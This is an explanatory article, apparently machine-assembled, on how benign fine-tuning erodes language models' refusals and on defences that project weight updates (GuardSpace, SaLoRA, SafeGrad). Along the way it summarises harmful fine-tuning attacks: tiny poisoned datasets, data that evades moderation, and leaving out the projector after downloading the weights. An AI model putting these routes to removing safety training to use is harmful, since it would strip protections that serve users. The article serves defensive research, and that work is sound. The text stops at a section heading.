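# Null-space and subspace constraints against safety drift in fine-tuning, and where flat-geometry assumptions fail

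## What is safety drift, and what does it mean to constrain an update?

Safety drift is the loss of a language model's trained safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, during later fine-tuning. It can happen even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. One family of defences limits the directions in which the model's weights can move, so that the model learns its new task while its answers to harmful requests stay the same. In 2026 critics objected that these defences assume a flat, fixed geometry, when the actual geometry is curved and shifts during training.

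### Refusals, and how harmless data erode them

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model continues ordinary text well. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it on example answers (instruction tuning) and by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The model learns to refuse harmful requests during this later stage.

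Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for instance a company's own support conversations. If θ stands for the weights of the chat model, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that makes the following sum small:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a prompt from the new data, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to that answer. The sum doesn't include harmful requests, so two changes that fit the new data equally well count as equally good, even if one of them stops the model from refusing those requests.

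Most of the experiments in this field use a form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix W, trains two smaller matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

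The classic demonstration of drift is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The share graded 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

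Newer models drift too. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after 200 LoRA steps on Alpaca, depending on the random seed. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. The same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, left both models' refusals intact. But GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points, so maths data cannot be assumed safe.

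Other measurements are just as uneven. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks and found that 15 of 16 models fine-tuned on harmless data refused less than before. Training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 64.5 points and Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3, though training on Dolly, another general instruction set, lowered Qwen3-4B's by 31. Fine-tuning can also make a model comply with fewer harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on the same harmless material in nine languages and found that this mostly happened with Qwen3-0.6B, possibly because training had made it a worse model.

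Qi and colleagues offered two guesses about why safety weakens: the model forgets its safety training, or being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Cao and colleagues tested a version of the first. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's activations (the numbers that its layers pass on) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held. The models therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the request ends, but where refusal has weakened, something fails between that point and the first word of the answer. Whether the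 shrinking gap causes the lost refusals is still unknown.

### Harmful score and task accuracy

Experiments on defences mostly report two numbers. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, and task accuracy is the model's accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Both are measured on the finished model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, adds that if a defence repairs the model after training, they are measured on the repaired model.

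*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a typical method to measure safety and task accuracy. The model answers 700 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails collection, none used in training. A classifier estimates the probability that each answer belongs to each of several harm categories, and an answer counts as harmful if any estimate exceeds 0.4. The paper measures task accuracy on 200 unseen test examples per task. For sentiment and news-topic labels, an output is correct if it contains the right label, and for GSM8K the final number must match.

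Neither number is very informative alone, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful score, and a model that nobody has fine-tuned has a nearly perfect one. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat has a harmful score of 2.4% and solves 13.8% of GSM8K problems. Ordinary LoRA training on clean GSM8K data raises those figures to 8.8% and 24.6%. When a tenth of the data is replaced with unsafe examples, the harmful score rises to 56.0%. The main results in this literature often come from such mixtures, so a large drop in harmful score may be weak evidence that a method prevents drift from harmless data.

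The classifier is also a weak point. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions, and the share of its Korean answers to harmful prompts that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. Three native Korean readers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written which answer, each found a rise too, but only about 40% to 75% as large. The classifier also flagged more answers to harmless prompts after the fine-tuning. A difference of two or three percentage points between rival defences deserves little weight on this evidence.

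As a control, Nikkumbh and colleagues gave the original model random weight changes that matched the size of the fine-tuning changes in every module. The flagged share moved by only +0.3 and −0.3 points, compared with +14.1 for the real fine-tune. The size of a weight change therefore cannot explain the drift by itself. Its direction also matters, and a constraint can control that direction.

### Directions, projectors and curvature

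A model's weight vector is a single column listing all of its weights. If a model had only two weights, the vector would be a point on a plane, and with three it would be a point in three-dimensional space. We can't picture a space with eight billion dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

A loss assigns a height to every such point. Its gradient, g, is the list of slopes at the current point, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest climb. Each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, by Δθ = −ηg, where the learning rate η is a small number.

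The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so (3, 4)·(2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. Two vectors are orthogonal, at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For a short step, the dot product also predicts how a loss will change:

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δθ

This is the first-order approximation, which treats the hillside as a flat tilted board. A step orthogonal to the gradient runs level across the board, so the predicted change is zero.

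A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. If one corner of a room is the origin, a single direction gives a line, and the two directions along the skirting boards give the floor. A projector is a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace. Projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the floor sets its height to zero, giving (3, 4, 0). If the columns of a matrix U have unit length and are at right angles to one another, UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span, and I − UUᵀ keeps only the part orthogonal to it, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. Multiplying a vector by the one-row matrix (0, 0, 1) gives the vector's height above the floor, so the null space of that matrix is the floor.

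A model with two weights can show how a projector works. Suppose the task loss has gradient (3, 4). Let a second loss, the safety loss, rise as the model becomes less likely to refuse a fixed set of harmful prompts, and let its gradient be (0, −1). An ordinary training step, −η(3, 4), lowers the task loss by about 25η and raises the safety loss by 4η. The projector removes the component of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient, leaving (3, 0). The new step lowers the task loss by only 9η, so the model learns more slowly, but the safety loss is unchanged to first order. If the task gradient were (0, 4), the projector would reduce it to zero and the model would not learn from that step.

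Real losses bend. Curvature is the rate at which a gradient changes as the weights move, and the first-order approximation ignores it. Take the safety loss S = x² − y, where x and y are the two weights. At the starting point (0, 0) its gradient is (0, −1), as in the example, so moving along x looks free. A step of 0.1 along x in fact raises S by 0.01, and a step of 1 raises it by 1: ten times the distance, a hundred times the harm. At the end of the longer step the gradient has become (2, −1), and moving further along x is no longer free even to first order. With many weights, a matrix H collects these rates of change, and the term missing from the approximation is, for short steps, ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. (Work on drift often uses a relative of H, the Fisher matrix, which measures how far a small weight change alters the model's output probabilities.)

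### The defence, and what it builds on

The defence finds, usually before fine-tuning, the directions in which a weight change would alter the model's answers to harmful prompts, and removes those directions from the fine-tuning update. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as a constrained problem, which is to minimise the task loss while the model's output on every harmful prompt changes by no more than a small amount ε. Nobody can check every harmful prompt, so the defence replaces this condition with a projector built from a sample, often a few hundred protected prompts. This works if the sample resembles the harmful requests that people will later make, the directions stay correct as the weights change, and the task can be learned using the remaining directions.

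Designers can build such a constraint from three sources. One is the model's activations on harmful prompts. A layer multiplies each input vector by its weight matrix W, so if the columns of X are the layer's inputs on these prompts, the constraint on the update ΔW is ΔW·X = 0. The weights may change, but the layer's outputs for these inputs must stay the same.

A designer can constrain the weights directly by computing the gradients of a safety loss on protected prompts and forbidding updates that have a component along those gradients, as in the two-weight example. This requires a loss that serves as a proxy for safety, typically one built from harmful prompts paired with refusals.

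The remaining material is the difference between two models. Subtracting the weights of an untrained or unsafe counterpart from those of the safety-trained model gives an alignment direction, which is the direction in which safety training moved the weights. This method requires a second set of weights, and if the two models also differ in helpfulness or style, the alignment direction includes those differences too.

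### Who can be constrained

A constraint on training binds only the party that runs the training. That party may be an honest fine-tuner who wants a better support assistant without losing the model's refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that their fine-tuned model has become less safe. If so, many of them will not seek out a defence and switch it on, and it would do more good as a default in the training software.

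The other is a provider that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, then gives them access to the result but not the weights. The provider can therefore constrain the update even if the customer would prefer otherwise. Qi and colleagues showed why it might want to. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Screening the uploads would not have been enough, because ten other examples raised the rate to 87.3% even though they contained no toxic content and were not flagged by the moderation tools the researchers tried. A projector acts on the update whatever the data look like, but experiments are needed to determine whether it withstands a customer who tries to get around it.

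Against someone who has downloaded the weights, it offers nothing. That person chooses the training code and can simply leave the projector out.

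## How can a projector leave a layer's response to harmful prompts unchanged?

Activation null-space projection restricts fine-tuning to updates that satisfy ΔW·X = 0, where the columns of X are the inputs a layer receives from the protected prompts. Such an update can still greatly change the layer's response to other inputs. The technique was first used in image classification, then in a method for correcting facts, and later in language-model safety.

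### From image classifiers to refusals

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm for this called Adam-NSCL. After the network learns a task, the algorithm summarises the inputs that the task's data sent to each layer, so it doesn't have to keep the data. For a layer with h-dimensional inputs, it stores one h × h matrix, which stays the same size however many tasks the network learns. During the next task, the standard optimiser Adam proposes each step, and the algorithm removes the part that would change the layer's response to the earlier inputs.

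Model editing has a similar problem. It aims to change one fact in a language model, such as the host city of the latest Olympic Games, without retraining. As edits accumulate, they damage other facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) recorded layer inputs for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and used one extra line of code to project every edit so that it would not change the layer's output for those inputs. In a test of 2,000 deliberately false edits to Llama-3-8B, 98.9% took hold with the projection, against 65.7% with MEMIT, the editing method it modified. A score for preserving closely related facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with the projection, and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

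Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace method applies the same projection to safety. It records the layer inputs that harmful prompts produce in a model that still refuses them, and builds the projector into a LoRA adapter.

### Building the projector

The first step is to run the protected prompts through the original model. At each layer, every token of every prompt arrives as a vector with d entries, where d is 4,096 for most weight matrices in Llama-2-7B. These vectors are the columns of X. The next step is to compute

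C = XXᵀ

which has d rows and d columns. For any direction e of length 1, the number eᵀCe equals ‖Xᵀe‖², the sum of the squared dot products of e with all the columns of X. It is zero only if e is at right angles to every recorded input.

An eigenvector of C is a direction that C stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which C does so. Here the eigenvalue measures how strongly the protected prompts use that direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means that they do not use it at all. GuardSpace collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Q̂ and forms the projector

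P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

Because every column of Q̂ is at right angles to every column of X, PX = 0.

Ordinary LoRA adds BA to the frozen weights. GuardSpace adds BAP, training B and A while P stays fixed. Its adapter starts from non-zero values B₀ and A₀, so it first subtracts their contribution from the frozen weights, giving W' = W − B₀A₀P. The model then starts out identical to the original. After training, the layer's outputs on the protected inputs are

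(W' + BAP)X = W'X + BA(PX) = W'X

and W'X equals WX, since B₀A₀PX is zero as well. B and A can take any values. Neither the training data nor the optimiser can break the identity, because P is part of the layer's formula and every update has to pass through it.

A layer with three inputs and one output is enough to see this at work. Let the only protected input be (1, 1, 0). Then P replaces the first two entries of a row with half their difference, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and leaves the third alone:

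P = [0.5, −0.5, 0; −0.5, 0.5, 0; 0, 0, 1]

Suppose fine-tuning would add the row (1, 0, 2) to the weights. That row would change the output on the protected input by 1. The projected row, (0.5, −0.5, 2), changes it by 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

An unprotected harmful prompt might have the similar input (1, 0.9, 0.1). The projected row changes the output by 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.25, compared with 1.2 for the original row, so the projector removes about four-fifths of the effect. On the input (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to the protected one, both rows change the output by 2, so the projector gives no protection.

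The effect on unprotected inputs also grows with the size of the update. If the update is a hundred times larger, its effect on (1, 1, 0) is still zero, but its effect on (1, 0.9, 0.1) grows from 0.25 to 25. How well the defence generalises to a new harmful prompt therefore depends on how much of the prompt's activations lies in the subspace spanned by the protected activations, and on how far training moves the adapter.

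Zhang and colleagues measured the equivalent quantity in a real model. They compared the model's internal representations of 180 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a different dataset from the one used to build the projector. The average distance between the representations was 9.71 with ordinary LoRA and 1.74 with GuardSpace. The projector's protection extends to prompts outside its sample, but it only reduces the change in their representations, and the algebra guarantees no minimum reduction.

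### From one layer to the whole model

Zhang and colleagues' proof covers a single layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and changing an early one could alter the inputs to all the later ones. Those altered inputs would no longer be columns of X, so the later layers' projectors would not cancel the updates' effect on them.

If every trained layer has its own projector, fine-tuning doesn't change any layer's inputs on a protected prompt. Nothing before the first trained layer has changed, so that layer receives the same inputs as in the original model. Its projector was built from those inputs, so the update has no effect on them and the layer's outputs stay the same. The operations between this layer and the next trained one contain no trained weights, so they also produce the same outputs as before. (Attention mixes information from several tokens, but they all belong to the same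 prompt, and X has a column for each of them.) The second trained layer therefore receives its original inputs too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. As a result, the model's output probabilities on the protected prompt are identical to those of the original model, apart from rounding.

Wang and colleagues state that, for Adam-NSCL, if every weight update at every layer maps the old task's recorded inputs to zero, the network's internal features and final outputs on that data stay the same throughout training.

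The argument for a null-space projector built from activations uses an algebraic identity rather than a derivative or an approximation, so it holds for steps of any length and any curvature of the safety loss. Within the allowed subspace, any loss that depends only on the model's outputs for the protected prompts is constant, however sharply it curves in other directions. The projector in the earlier two-weight example used only the slope at the starting point, so it failed on longer steps.

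The identity carries over from one layer to the next only if every trained layer has a projector and the biases, embeddings and normalisation weights stay frozen. The text before the prompt must also stay the same. Each token's activations depend on everything before it, so putting a different system prompt in front of a protected request produces new inputs, which the identity doesn't cover.

The side of the adapter on which the projector sits also matters. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) put it on the output side. They ran about 300 harmful prompts, together with safe responses, through the original model and collected the layer's outputs, WX. They used the leading directions of these outputs as the columns of a matrix U, and multiplied the adapter's output by I − UUᵀ. The adapter can then add nothing along these directions, which the original outputs mainly occupy, but it can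 still add to the layer's output at right angles to them.

Suppose the original output on a harmful prompt is (3, 0) and the adapter would add (1, 2). SaLoRA removes the 1, giving (3, 2), whereas a projector on the input side would have left the output at (3, 0). The next layer in SaLoRA therefore receives a changed input, and the layer-by-layer argument fails at the first step. Li and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserved safety better than the other adapter methods they tried. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this result; in their setup SaLoRA ranked below every other defence, and they left it out of their comparison.

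### Where exactness ends

GuardSpace records activations only on prompts, so the identity covers only the first token of the answer. The model computes the probabilities for that token at the last token of the prompt, and they stay the same. The model then takes its chosen token as a new input, and X has no column for the activations at that position. A fine-tuned model could start its answer with "I" exactly as often as before, but continue with "can" where the original continued with "cannot".

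Even so, protecting the first token may help a lot. In the weakened models that Cao and colleagues studied, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had faded by the last token before the answer. If the recorded prompts include the formatting tokens that come before an answer, the projector holds the activations fixed at that position. Recording the refusals as well, as SaLoRA does, would extend the identity to the whole answer. A model that always picks the most probable token would then give the same refusal, word for word, to a protected prompt.

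Longer recordings also make it more likely that P is zero, which would prevent the adapter from learning anything. P is nonzero only if C has eigenvalues of zero, and a matrix C with 4,096 rows has them only if the columns of X fail to span all 4,096 dimensions. At 20 tokens per prompt, 205 prompts already give 4,100 columns, and the 520 prompts that Zhang and colleagues use would give 10,400. Some eigenvalues may still be zero if enough columns are linear combinations of others, but nothing guarantees this.

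In practice, researchers keep directions whose eigenvalues are small but not exactly zero. Wang and colleagues write that expecting exact zeros is unrealistic, and they keep every direction whose eigenvalue is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one. In an 18-layer image network they set the multiple to 50, and the eigenvalues of the kept directions made up less than 5% of the total at every layer. Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues give no cut-off for GuardSpace. Their equations require eigenvalues of zero, but their diagram shows "≈ 0". The adapter learned its tasks, which it could do only if some directions were kept, so either some eigenvalues were exactly zero or the code used a threshold.

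The choice matters because a threshold gives up the exact identity. Let s be the sum of the eigenvalues of the kept directions. Then the entries of PX have squares that add up to s, and the change in the layer's outputs on the protected inputs satisfies

‖BAPX‖ ≤ ‖BA‖·√s

where ‖BA‖ is the most by which BA can stretch a vector. With s = 0 the right-hand side is zero for any adapter. With s above zero it grows in proportion to the adapter, so the size of the update matters again. The next layer also receives slightly altered inputs, and the equalities that ran through the whole model become approximations whose errors can build up.

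Adding a second protected input, (1, 1, 0.1), to the three-input example shows the trade-off between protecting outputs and learning. C now has eigenvalues of about 4.005, 0.005 and 0. An exact projector keeps only the direction with eigenvalue 0 and reduces the desired row (1, 0, 2) to (0.5, −0.5, 0). Both protected outputs stay the same, but the adapter can no longer use the third input. If the projector instead keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01, it keeps two. The row becomes roughly (0.45, −0.55, 1.97), which preserves almost all of the learning on the third input, but the protected outputs move by about −0.1 and +0.1. Without a projector, they would have moved by 1 and 1.2.

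Protecting more prompts therefore covers more harmful requests but leaves less room for learning, unless the designer tolerates a larger error. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for continual learning, lists the restricted update space as a weakness of Adam-NSCL.

Results from older methods suggest that the errors occur in practice. In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), Adam-NSCL's accuracy on earlier tasks drops by an average of 2.98, 3.66 and 7.19 percentage points on three image benchmarks. Some of that loss may come from test images that differ from the recorded ones, since even an exact null space would not protect the responses to those test images.

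Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main results and then extended the editing to 10,000 facts. Performance held at 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000. They point out that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee holds only for that sample. Large-scale editing also weakened refusals. AlphaEdit's sample consisted of encyclopaedia facts, so it included nothing to protect refusals.

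### Choosing where the adapter starts

GuardSpace has a second part, which concerns the adapter's starting values. LoRA usually starts with B at zero. Zhang and colleagues instead start from a piece of the original weight matrix that seems to matter little for harmful prompts. They find it with a singular value decomposition, or SVD, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

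WC = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by C before splitting it into pieces gives more weight to the input directions that harmful prompts use most. The larger a piece's σ, the more that piece then contributes to the layer's response to those prompts. Multiplying each piece by C⁻¹ undoes the weighting, so the pieces add up to W again. GuardSpace freezes the pieces with large σ and builds B₀ and A₀ from the 128 with the smallest σ.

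The projector needs C to have eigenvalues of zero, but the initialisation needs C⁻¹, which doesn't exist if any eigenvalue is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add small positive numbers to the diagonal of C until they can invert it. For the initialisation, they use 520 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For the projector, they use 520 from a set that the paper calls RealToxicityPrompts, although its citation and download link both lead to SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse. The whole preparation took about 17 minutes on one data-centre GPU for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and is needed only once per model.

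To check the initialisation, they deleted the smallest pieces from the model without any fine-tuning. Even with 1,024 pieces deleted, the model complied with only about 2% to 5% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, another test set. This supports the idea that refusals don't depend on those pieces, but the experiments show that training the pieces isn't safe.

### What GuardSpace achieved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on sentiment labels (SST-2), news topics (AGNEWS) and GSM8K. In their preprint, the harmful score averaged 40.53% for LoRA, 8.13% for AsFT, a rival defence that penalises weight changes pointing away from the alignment direction, and 2.40% for GuardSpace. Task accuracy averaged 67.53%, 67.87% and 69.75% in the same order, so GuardSpace's constraint didn't reduce average accuracy on these tasks. The published version adds dialogue summarisation, and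 the average harmful scores become 43.10%, 8.10% and 2.70%.

Small differences between these numbers mean little. The preprint reports a harmful score of 2.4% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the published version reports 4.4%. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be in a test with 250 prompts, where one answer changes the score by 0.4 points. The published version also adds a defence called SABT, which restricts how far training can change the first few tokens of an answer. On GSM8K, SABT's harmful score was 4.0% and GuardSpace's was 3.6%, but SABT's model solved 21.8% of the problems, compared with 28.0% for GuardSpace's.

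These results come from training sets in which 100 of the 1,000 examples are harmful, so they mainly test resistance to poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of harmful examples on GSM8K, and the main GSM8K scores are the ones in the 10% row:

| Harmful share of training data | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
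| 10% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 15.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

On clean data, GuardSpace does no better than AsFT and leads plain LoRA by six points. On this evidence, there is little reason to prefer GuardSpace's projector to AsFT's penalty when fine-tuning on harmless maths problems. GuardSpace's advantage appears when the data contain harmful examples and grows with their number. LoRA's score falls by 22 points between the 10% and 15% rows, then rises again. More harmful data should not make a model safer, so chance must strongly affect individual entries.

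The adapter's form, BAP, may explain why poisoned data have so little effect. During training, a token with input x influences the adapter only through Px. The gradient for A is Bᵀδ(Px)ᵀ and the gradient for B is δ(APx)ᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If Px is zero, both gradients are zero, and so is the adapter's output, BAPx. The tokens of harmful training prompts that resemble the protected ones therefore contribute almost nothing to the adapter's gradients. The answer tokens still produce gradients, because GuardSpace never recorded their activations.

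On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, the method also worked for four other models. Compared with LoRA, it lowered the harmful score from 30.0% to 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B, from 50.0% to 2.8% for Gemma-2-9B, from 60.0% to 12.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 74.0% to 12.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two models had already scored 10.4% and 9.6% before any fine-tuning, and a projector preserves a model's existing responses, including harmful ones.

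These comparisons have a flaw, because the LoRA baseline uses rank 8 on two kinds of attention matrix, while GuardSpace trains 128 components. Removing one part of GuardSpace at a time gives cleaner evidence. The harmful scores, again with 10% harmful data, were:

| Version | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, AGNEWS | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AGNEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
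| Initialisation without projector | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Projector without initialisation | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| Both | 3.6% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |

Removing the projector raises the harmful score on GSM8K from 3.6% to 52.0%, and the other three columns show similar increases. The initialisation alone gives almost no protection. On AGNEWS, it makes Llama-2 far less safe than plain LoRA does, even though it starts training from the parts of the weight matrix that harmful prompts use least. A model can still refuse harmful prompts after those parts are removed, but stop refusing when training changes them.

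The initialisation seems mainly to improve accuracy. With the projector in place, it raises Llama-2's accuracy from 26.2% to 28.0% on GSM8K and from 67.3% to 85.6% on AGNEWS. The AGNEWS gain is less certain, because plain LoRA scores 64.7% on AGNEWS in this comparison but 84.3% in the main results. The preprint gives 64.7% as the original model's accuracy, so a copying error is likely.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the null-space projector with a random one, and the model then complied with nearly every harmful request. Not just any restriction on the adapter, then, would have preserved the refusals. But the random projector did much worse than no projector, at least early in training, and merely restricting learning should not have that effect. Until someone explains this result, the table above is better evidence that the null space is what protects the refusals.

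## How do methods that project gradients or weight changes work?

Gradient projection removes the part of a training step that would raise a safety loss. It relies on a first-order approximation, so it protects the model only over short steps, whereas GuardSpace's projector holds a layer's outputs fixed by an algebraic identity. Other methods compare the weight change with the alignment direction, which is the direction safety training moved the weights, and suppress any part of the change that points elsewhere. The two approaches seem to conflict, because the first keeps updates away from safety directions and the second keeps them along one.

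### Orthogonal gradients in continual learning

In 2017 Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores some examples from each earlier task. Before every step on a new task, GEM computes the new task's loss gradient g and the loss gradient gₖ on each old task's stored examples. If g·gₖ is zero or positive for every old task, the step raises none of the old losses to first order, and GEM takes it unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces g with the closest vector that meets this condition for every old task.

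Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, stores gradients instead of examples. At the end of a task, it records gradients that describe how the network's outputs on a sample of the task's data would change if each weight changed. It then removes any component of later updates that lies along those gradients.

GEM and OGD differ when a step on the new task would also lower the old loss. Suppose the protected gradient is (−1, 1) and the new task's gradient is (−1, 3). Their dot product is 4, so the step would lower the old loss, and GEM leaves it unchanged. A rule like OGD's, which removes components of either sign, would reduce the gradient to (1, 1) and lose that improvement. OGD removes helpful components too because it is designed to preserve the old outputs, not improve them.

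OGD also keeps using gradients computed at the end of the old task after the weights have moved. GEM recomputes its gradients at the current weights, which is a form of tracking.

### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, treat safety as the old task. They assume that the provider running the fine-tuning keeps a small trusted set of harmful prompts, 100 in most of their experiments. Each training step computes a task gradient g from the customer's data and a safety gradient s from the trusted set. If g·s is negative, the gradients conflict, and SafeGrad replaces g with

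g′ = g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

which is orthogonal to s. If there is no conflict, g′ is simply g. The model then moves by −η(g′ + ρs), where ρ sets the weight of the safety gradient and is normally 1.

Take g = (3, −1) and s = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4 and ‖s‖² is 2, so g′ = (3, −1) + 2(−1, 1) = (1, 1). To first order, the possible steps have these effects:

| Gradient used for the step | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
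|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone, (3, −1) | −10η | +4η |
| Task plus safety gradient, no projection, (2, 0) | −6η | +2η |
| Projected task gradient, (1, 1) | −2η | 0 |
| Projected task gradient plus safety gradient, (0, 2) | +2η | −2η |

Adding the two gradients still makes the model less safe. Projection prevents that, but the full SafeGrad step then raises the task loss because the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction) is −0.89.

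Real gradients conflict far less. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients when the customer's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all were. Even at −0.16, a full SafeGrad step lowers the task loss 81% as much as an ordinary step if the gradients have equal length.

These cosines also mean that the projection removes little. At −0.05, the removed component has 5% of the gradient's length. At 0.02, the projection removes nothing, so protection has to come from the added safety gradient. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca weakens refusals, so a cosine near zero at one step is poor evidence that a whole training run will be safe.

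The choice of safety loss also matters. A common loss trains the model to reproduce a stored refusal. SafeGrad instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the current and original models' next-token probabilities on the trusted prompts. The two models are identical at the start, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The first step therefore has no safety gradient to project against.

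After a small weight change Δθ, the gradient of the KL loss is approximately FΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the trusted prompts. If fine-tuning keeps moving the weights in the direction −g, where g is the task gradient, Δθ is a positive multiple of −g. Then g·FΔθ is negative whenever the change affects the model's answers to those prompts, so even harmless data can produce a conflict between the two gradients. With the KL loss, SafeGrad responds to drift that has already begun and pulls the model back towards its original answers.

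Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to label the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the training data. The harmful score averaged 49.4% after ordinary training and 4.0% with SafeGrad, while task accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. As the share of harmful data grew, SafeGrad's harmful score barely changed, but the score for SafeInstr, a defence that mixes refusals into the training data, rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. With ten trusted examples, SafeGrad's harmful score was 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using the stored-refusal loss. The trusted examples, the harmful training examples and the test prompts all came from versions of BeaverTails, which probably makes the problem easier.

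It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the projection. At 20% harmful data, SafeGrad with the stored-refusal loss had a harmful score of 11.7%, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr, which doesn't project. But SafeInstr mixes its 100 refusals in with 1,000 other examples, while SafeGrad adds a full-strength safety gradient at every step. A cleaner test would keep the KL gradient and switch off only the projection. The KL version needed nearly four times the GPU memory-time of ordinary fine-tuning.

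SafeGrad's algorithm multiplies the combined gradient by a learning rate, but the experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam, which also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. After rescaling, the step may no longer be orthogonal to the safety gradient. If rescaling halves the second entry of the projected gradient (1, 1), the result is (1, 0.5), and a step against that vector raises the safety loss by 0.5η. Adam-NSCL avoids this by projecting the step after Adam computes it. In SafeGrad, the added safety gradient may make up for the error, but the exact zero in the table no longer holds.

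### SPF and low-rank safety gradients

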